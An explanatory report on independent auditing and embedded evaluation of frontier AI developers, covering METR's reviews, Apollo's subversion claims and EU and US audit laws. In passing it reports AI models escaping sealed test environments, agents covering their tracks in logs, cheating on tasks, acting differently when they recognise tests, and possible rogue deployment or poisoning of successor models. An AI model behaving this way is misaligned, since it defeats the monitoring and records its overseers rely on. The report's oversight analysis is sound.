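Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review, on misalignment, "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

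For the November review, which covered automated research, METR had the private report and extensive internal data, and it interviewed employees. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher true figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

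Anthropic has a partial defense, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and the public sentence may have been true. But a reader would have taken the sentence to mean that Anthropic was clearly below 2, when Anthropic thought the question was close. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing released models or grading published policies, so it is probably the best example so far of what a claim audit can add.

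The finding came late, however. METR published it 16 weeks after July 15, by which time Anthropic had newer models.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

Suppose 100 developers each claim to be safe and 20 of them have a serious flaw. An audit that finds 30% of flaws will catch six of the 20. The other 94 developers get a clean result, but 14 of them have a flaw, so the chance of a flaw after a clean audit is about 15%. An audit that finds 80% of flaws will catch 16. That leaves four flawed developers among the 84 with clean results, or about 5%.

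In general, if $p$ is the probability of a serious flaw before the audit and $d$ is the share of flaws that the audit finds, then

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

This example uses invented numbers and audits that never report a flaw that isn't there. A clean result from the weaker audit lowers the probability of a flaw only from 20% to 15%, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

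A second audit helps if it can find flaws the first one missed. Two independent audits that each find 30% of flaws would lower the probability of a flaw to about 11%. If both auditors read the same documents and miss the same flaws, the probability stays at 15%.

Better access should raise the share of flaws that an audit finds. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. The reasoning can help the evaluator tell whether a model that answers poorly is unable to do better or is declining to help. "Grey-box" access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which makes measurements less noisy. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal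 activity and retrain the model, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't.

A company's own test results and methods can show outside evaluators what the company failed to check. With more time, evaluators can fix a faulty test and run it again. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues point out that more access can also reduce false alarms.

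Giving evaluators access creates risks for the developer. They could work out a model's size from its word probabilities, or carry what they learn at one company to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods other industries use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and separation of duties.

Their argument relies on earlier research and discussions with experts, and they don't give a detection rate for each level of access. Nobody knows whether the detection rate of METR's reviews is closer to 30% or 80%. Planting known flaws and counting how many the auditors find would give a rough estimate, but the flaws would have to be hard to find. Anthropic's researchers tried something similar with a model trained to have a hidden objective, and METR objected that the planted behavior was so broad and easy to trigger that finding it revealed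 little about whether auditors could find subtler problems.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues try to make such differences in confidence clear. They define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition covers misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. It also covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

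One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Depending on the level, auditors might need access to a model's internals, its training processes, records of the company's computing use and governance, and the company's staff.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
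| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company, more holistically | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions accepted without checking | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough verification to rule out significant deception by the company | The same full range, with the highest confidence | Not yet feasible |

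The scale makes it harder for a company to present a light review as a thorough one. Three of the paper's coauthors work at METR, so its rating of METR's work as AAL-1 isn't entirely independent, though the rating is modest. METR's work on automated research in November 2026 had some features of AAL-2, including interviews and extensive company data, but it covered only one kind of risk. The October review relied on a single company document and fell far short of AAL-2.

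Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to expire when they stop being true. A finding about Anthropic's July models would then expire once the company had substantially more capable ones.

### Could a developer fool the auditor?

METR didn't claim that its early work would hold up against a company determined to game it. Lucas Sato of METR wrote on LessWrong that the 2025 GPT-5 report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". He was answering a question about redactions in the report and explaining why it was reasonable for OpenAI to review the text before publication. He didn't say that OpenAI could have gamed the assessment, but METR's methods would have allowed it.

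METR used an assurance checklist with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The checklist works well against honest mistakes, because a specific question can make a company discover that it was wrong. But a company willing to lie could confirm every assumption on it. Private interviews were meant to catch such lies, but the October 2025 review included only one.

Concealment can undo most of the benefit of a good audit. Suppose an audit finds 80% of the flaws that a company doesn't know about but only 20% of those it is hiding. If the company hides any serious flaws it has, a clean result lowers the probability of a serious flaw in the earlier example from 20% to about 17%.

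An adversarial audit assumes that the developer or its model may appear safer than it is. METR's later reviews were only partly adversarial. In May 2026, METR relied on Anthropic's summaries of its conversations with the five employees, and in October on Anthropic's report alone. The November review was considerably stronger because METR could compare the public report with a private one and with internal data. But Anthropic still supplied the data, and a company that wanted to mislead METR could have written a misleading private report too.

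METR gained more control over publication. In May it wrote that it wanted companies to be able to redact sensitive information but to have no general right to veto a review. Anthropic still had a veto in October, but METR described only redaction rights for the November review. Removing the veto protects readers against a company suppressing bad findings, but does little if the company prevents the auditor from making those findings.

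### Who chooses the question?

Even an excellent audit of a developer's claim may not help if the developer has made the wrong claim. OpenAI limited what METR could recommend and didn't ask it to judge whether the thresholds were valid. It also didn't ask METR to consider a better-funded actor, such as a biology startup that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result. Anthropic decides which threats its risk reports cover. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the August report left cyberattacks out of the main threats.

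The auditor's expertise also limits what an audit covers. METR didn't review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. In August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had lasted eleven months without anyone there noticing. METR might not have found the gap either, but a reader who saw its favorable verdicts could easily have assumed they covered the whole report.

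Anthropic can also go without a full review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promised only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers at Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not when he wrote.

The objection is strong, but auditors don't have to accept a developer's framing. In May, METR challenged Anthropic's assumption that only full automation would be dangerous. In March, it pointed out that Anthropic's case would weaken if another major developer used Claude at scale with poorer safeguards, and said Anthropic should state this condition explicitly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria rather than only check a company's preferred tests.

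METR has also responded more broadly by making its own assessments, as it had for four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. On the day it published the November review, it released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the review, METR examined whether Anthropic had supported its claims about the July models, while the separate assessment let it examine what was causing the acceleration and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to Scripps News, METR ruled out growth in training computation as the cause, thought AI itself was probably responsible for much of the speedup, and found no bottleneck holding progress back. METR cautioned that the speedup might apply only to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade.

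An independent assessment takes more work and still depends on the company for evidence. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

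## Evaluators working inside companies

An auditor who relies on what a developer provides can form too favorable an impression. The model may behave well only when it recognizes a test, and the company may share favorable evidence and leave out the rest, sometimes without anyone intending to mislead. An adversarial audit has to allow for both.

Running more tests doesn't help much if the model can recognize them. A test usually has a tidy task, invented files and a planted temptation, while real work inside a company is long and messy. To find out how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, an auditor needs records of that work, which only the company has.

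With one-sided evidence, what matters is who does the choosing. Suppose a company has run 20 safety tests and three had alarming results. If its staff choose ten to show the auditor, they can choose ten clean ones. If the auditor instead draws ten at random from the full list, the chance of missing all three alarming results is

$$\frac{10}{20}\times\frac{9}{19}\times\frac{8}{18}\approx 0.11$$

or about 11%. But the auditor has to know that the list is complete. Someone who works in the building, reads internal records and talks to the people who ran the tests is more likely to hear about a 21st.

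### Apollo's case for working inside

Apollo Research argued in July that a model might show signs of scheming during training and lose or hide them before training ends. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which Apollo published on September 29, extended the argument to the period after training but before release.

In that period, a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment inside the company or try to poison its successor, for example by tampering with that model's training data. Even a perfect test of the finished model would come too late to prevent this.

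The danger also depends on the company running the model, including whether its monitors cover every place the model runs and how its staff respond to alarms. Two companies could run identical models and face very different risks, but an outsider who can only send questions to the model would get the same answers from both.

Apollo's main example was the Hugging Face break-in, which happened well before any final testing. This is a strong argument about models escaping their developers' control, but a weaker one about all meaningful outside testing. To learn whether a criminal could talk a model into helping with a weapon, an evaluator should test the finished model, because that is the one the criminal would use. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, remote access to the model and its unedited reasoning, plus OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, were enough to uncover a great deal of cheating.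 Apollo also has a stake in the answer, since it wrote in the same post that it had been taking steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator.

### Four claims to check

Apollo proposed a design the next day, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer makes specific safety claims, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them, and the public can read the result. Apollo called its principles a minimal starting point and took many of them from auditing in other high-stakes industries. It also warned that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

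Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) supplied the claims. Apollo narrowed the question to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. It argued that a developer must be able to say four things with confidence:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert.
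- No model ever attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

An outsider with access to the finished model can partly check the claim about evaluations. Checking the claim about training requires the training data, the rules for rewarding the model, and a record of what the developer changed when something went wrong. Checking the other two claims requires logs of internal use and access to the monitoring systems.

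Assessors will find it very hard to establish from logs that a model "never attempted" something. If they examine $n$ randomly chosen runs and find no attempt, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly $3/n$. After 3,000 clean runs, that limit is about one in 1,000, so a company with a million runs could still have had up to 1,000 attempts. These figures hold only if the assessors would recognize an attempt.

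In practice, evaluators would need automated monitors to search all the runs. The claim that no model attempted subversion would then be only as reliable as the claim that the monitors would notice an attempt. Apollo is right to want the same people to examine both claims.

The logs may not be reliable either. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the hacks of summer 2026. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions, treating them as security-critical infrastructure. Embedded evaluators have an advantage here because, before relying on a log, they can ask who or what can change it.

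### The first visits

The 2026 arrangements began early in the year, when one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents. METR (2026) described such exercises as a way to find vulnerabilities and to work out how best to embed outsiders in AI companies.

The researcher's 26-page report went to Anthropic. Only some METR staff saw it, in a redacted version, so most of METR had to trust a colleague's account of it. METR published more detailed findings in May as part of its Frontier Risk Report.

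A similar pilot at OpenAI ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and both could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA reports that the researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed.

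Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. They assessed the monitoring system only as it existed up to July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The public summary is therefore good evidence that the system had serious gaps in July, but much weaker evidence of how safe it was by October.

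### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was a different kind of audit because it followed an incident. On July 28, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to Tom's Guide, the researchers would examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior.

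OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher examine its internal records of the incident. They initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said there were no good methods for understanding what AI agents are doing when many of them work together, as they had in this case.

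The public still learned a good deal from the report, which was published on August 26. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, credited the outside team with revealing the scale of the incident. The team could reconstruct events from OpenAI's records, but the six days allowed under the terms were far too few to establish that nothing similar had happened elsewhere in the company. OpenAI could also redact the report, which led some readers to dispute its independence.

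METR later also began investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models had got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed and into the systems of outside organizations.

### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies later made a vaguer commitment to outside auditors in a White House accord.

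Six days after the essay, Anthropic named its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted embedded evaluators to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. The evaluators could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and find its blind spots.

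Evaluators working inside a company have a much broader job than testing a model. Anthropic conceded that many details were unsettled, and that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also had other business with Anthropic, which conflicted with a standard of independence that more than 100 researchers set out in an open letter the same day.

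Publication was the hard part of the negotiations that followed. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV, cited a person familiar with the talks as saying that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. On October 14, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments.

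### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the next day that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

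METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about the company's systems. The arrangement does that fairly well on paper. The main exception is model architecture, which matters for safety as well as for commercial reasons. An architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers, rather than in readable text, would weaken every monitor that relies on the text. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that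 Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it, which leaves the decision with Anthropic.

Anthropic withholds architecture details because the evaluators may also work with its competitors. For the same reason, the METR team works separately from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The worry about leaks is plausible. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public infrastructure, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

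This separation limits the comparisons between companies that only an outsider could make. A METR employee who knows how Anthropic handles a monitoring failure can't discuss it with a colleague who is studying OpenAI. METR could publish findings on each company, but the redactions in one report might remove what a reader needs to compare it with the other.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

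Accenture's position is less clear. In September, Anthropic presented the partnership as a step toward evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. In October, it said all its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So Accenture, the first company Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, apparently did not yet have the access that was meant to define the role.

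### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. It started from a list of questions and gave each group the access it considered necessary for that group's question. According to ITPro, this access could include unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

Apollo will examine the four claims about subversion it published in October. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this form of training, the model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success. Transluce will study the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training.

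Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, will analyze what happens inside models as OpenAI trains them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that mainly helps a developer find bugs isn't checking the developer's claims on behalf of others, as an auditor would.

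The table compares the main arrangements. It omits Accenture's, because Anthropic was still working out the details when it announced the partnership.

| Arrangement | Team and length | Systems and staff open to the assessor | Scope, and who sets it | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, early 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Attacks on those systems | Full report to Anthropic; redacted copy for some METR staff; more findings published in May |
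| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | The monitoring system as of July 21 | OpenAI may redact, and the evaluators can't independently disclose it; broad public summary |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Three people, six days on site | Internal records of the incident | One incident | OpenAI may redact; public report |
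| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors have, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Broad, covering risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic may redact narrow categories but has no veto; METR may dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, intervention records and monitoring systems; pre-approved staff, others on request | Four claims, agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI may redact confidential material, and Apollo may explain the effect; two public reports |
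| METR at OpenAI, from November | First of two intended assessments | Versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from one run | OpenAI and METR agree on the run and the access; METR sets priorities within it | Reports to come |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents, and pre-approved researchers | Late-training alignment tests, agreed with OpenAI | No public results about models used only internally |
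| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Internal models and systems, including training runs | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings mainly for OpenAI; some published |

The arrangements differ most in who decides where to look. At Anthropic, METR can follow a lead from a training record to a deployment decision and then to the person who made it. At OpenAI, it can choose its own searches and experiments, but only within one training run. If METR found signs that a problem began in an earlier run, it would apparently have to negotiate access to that run.

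The restriction on Transluce matters because a company's most capable models are often ones it hasn't released. Transluce can tell OpenAI, but not the public, that its tests fail on such a model.

### What Apollo may publish from conversations

Apollo accepted an unusual condition that it can't publish information based on its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls its confirmation an attestation.

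Suppose an OpenAI employee mentions to an Apollo researcher that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish the finding if the gap is there. If there are no usable records, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the employee's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the employee had said.

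The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken and an auditor shouldn't publish gossip. The right to report a refusal also puts some pressure on OpenAI to confirm things that are true. But the rule works least well where records are missing, which is where an auditor most needs people to talk. A reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to attest to something can't tell whether it was a minor misunderstanding or a serious failure.

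OpenAI has also agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. That may be hard to enforce, because a passage about a failed safeguard can easily be both embarrassing and confidential. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is probably the stronger protection, because it gives readers a reason to be suspicious if OpenAI removes too much.

### How much a small team can check

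Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubted that even the METR team at Anthropic was large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. They would have as much to read as any employee while also designing their own tests, so something would go unreviewed. Krell called the arrangement a real step but thought readers should treat its findings as pilot results. He would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic added evaluators as its models became more capable.

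The experience with Hugging Face supports him. Three people investigating a single incident had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they didn't fully trust, so six people can't provide assurance about everything a company of Anthropic's size does.

The evaluators may not have to read every record. A tax inspector doesn't read every return, but people fill theirs in more carefully because they don't know which ones the inspector will read. Similarly, if the METR team can open any record that isn't in an excluded category, Anthropic's staff can't know in advance which records need to look good. A team of the same size with a fixed scope has much less of this effect, because staff know where it will look.

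Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Bank examiners come from a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. An examiner who found something alarming could also expect the regulator to act. METR can publish its finding and hope that Anthropic or a government responds.

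It is too early to judge the employee-like access by its results. METR's November finding that Anthropic's public report understated the company's acceleration shows what deep access can produce. But METR began that work in mid-August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so it is unclear how much the arrangement contributed to the finding.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between the September pledges and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The reasons for the dismissals are disputed.

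OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond this and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It called what happened a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

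The researchers reject this explanation. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever leaking any and called the stated reason a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that the cause was how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

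In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts. It may have good reasons not to, since the evidence could be confidential or concern private individuals. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule and OpenAI enforced it more harshly because of their views.

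Either way, the dismissals affect how much an embedded evaluator can learn, because an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after working closely with METR may say as little as possible to the next assessor. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help, because employees could then speak freely within them. At Anthropic, staff may share information by default unless it belongs to an excluded category. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI approves who may talk.

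### Does OpenAI's offer meet Altman's pledge?

All three dismissed researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from the promise of employee-like access. They argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements to their access. He asked his colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

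Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts it but isn't on the approved list.

Access to Slack matters because assessors can only request documents they know or suspect exist. A search of staff messages might reveal an argument about a strange test result that nobody mentioned in a formal report. Von Arx said interviews similarly help evaluators find out what they are missing.

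OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the list and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the claims being assessed. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge.

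The evaluators have been more restrained in public, but they accepted weaker terms than the standards they had published earlier. METR wrote in October that outside researchers would "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Apollo said in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but its agreement lets OpenAI withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property.

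This doesn't make either group hypocritical, because an evaluator that refuses every imperfect offer learns little. Apollo's principles describe embedded evaluations as a good first step even while the rules are unsettled. Apollo's six people will see training data and unreleased models that remote tests would not have shown them. Mowshowitz is very critical of the terms but thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and that all four investigations are worth doing.

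OpenAI's defense is better as an explanation of why the first agreements are narrow than as an argument that they fulfill the pledge. "Employee-like" has a meaning even without industry standards, since an OpenAI employee can read internal messages and doesn't need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. Anthropic gave METR much more freedom a month earlier, and it had no standards to follow either.

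Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would still be true if OpenAI added Slack. Apollo might find that monitors miss subversive reasoning, and Transluce might find that an alignment test is badly designed. But nobody has been asked to find out whether managers delayed a release when OpenAI's safety framework required it, or whether they overruled a warning.

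OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, so it could still meet the pledge later. It has preliminarily agreed to have METR conduct a broader assessment of its monitoring, though the two have not settled the scope. It also plans a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release a model. Access to that information would bring an outsider closer to checking the company's conduct as well as its models.

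## Governments as clients, rule-makers and rivals

METR and Apollo gained access to Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. A government can make outside evaluators less dependent on such invitations by hiring them itself or by requiring companies to undergo outside audits. It can also test models with its own staff, which could leave outside evaluators with less to do.

### What governments buy

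The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces them. In May 2025, the Commission invited bids for technical help with enforcement. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) gives the contract's value as €9 million, divided into six lots. The lots cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cybersecurity, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider effects on society.

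The Act allows the AI Office to monitor whether companies comply and to evaluate their models. The European Commission can then ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model. The office wanted contractors to help with this monitoring, particularly with assessing the risks from these models, according to the Commission's tender notice, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the group's job as working out how someone might use AI to help make such weapons, building tests for those scenarios, and assessing frontier models. The other members include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI (SecureBio, 2026). SaferAI therefore works for the regulator of the developers whose safety frameworks it publicly grades.

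The six lots are worth €9 million in total, an average of €1.5 million each. At least five organizations share the lot that FAR.AI's group won, so an equal split of an average-sized lot would give each of them at most €300,000. That would help a small nonprofit, but it wouldn't pay for a large team for long.

SecureBio counts this as its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR also provides technical assistance to the AI Office and has worked with the UK AI Security Institute.

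In May 2025, the British government awarded a £720,000 contract to deliver the next edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The contractor's task was to find and recruit the experts, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025). The institute hosts the report's secretariat, but the department said it needed an outside organization to contract, employ and pay the experts.

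Another British contract is much smaller but closer to an audit. *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a notice on the government's Find Tender procurement site, shows offers of about £64,000 to review how the UK institute assesses risk. As with a developer, people have more reason to trust a review of the institute's methods if someone else writes it.

Most of these contracts pay for methods and expertise. FAR.AI's assessments of frontier models could matter more, because its client has legal power to act on the results. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a nonprofit in that role would not need the developer's invitation.

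Small groups may struggle to win such work. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, written by someone who runs a procurement company, argued that AI safety organizations lack experience applying for EU tenders. The writer has a business interest in the subject, though the post offered free help. Consultancies are used to bidding for public contracts, and one of them, Technopolis Group, announced in *AI safety project work* (2026) that it was working for the AI Office on risks to society.

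### The European code and the state laws

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer chooses the evaluators, and can go without them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. Because there are only a few dozen evaluation organizations worldwide, developers may be able to use the second exception fairly often.

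Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer meets its obligations under the law and assesses the internal controls it uses to comply. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

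The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the fee can't depend on the result and that neither side may otherwise have a financial interest in the other. The developer must also give the auditor access to its records, including, according to Wilson Sonsini, the unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form.

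The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the report, within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. So an auditor could describe a serious problem in a passage that the developer redacts, with no assurance that anyone in the Illinois government will read it.

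Neither California nor New York requires audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. California instead decided to certify auditors under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. A state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) by the start of 2028.

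The law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), allows individuals, universities, nonprofits and companies to act as AI auditors and apply for the designation. An applicant must submit its qualifications and proposed methods. The agency will consider the applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses. These companies may pay the auditor at market rates.

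Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but a company might want to because, if someone sues it over harm from its AI, the court can consider whether it had an audit that followed a recognized standard. Such an audit would count in the company's favor without settling the case. How strong an incentive this is will depend on how courts treat the first few audits.

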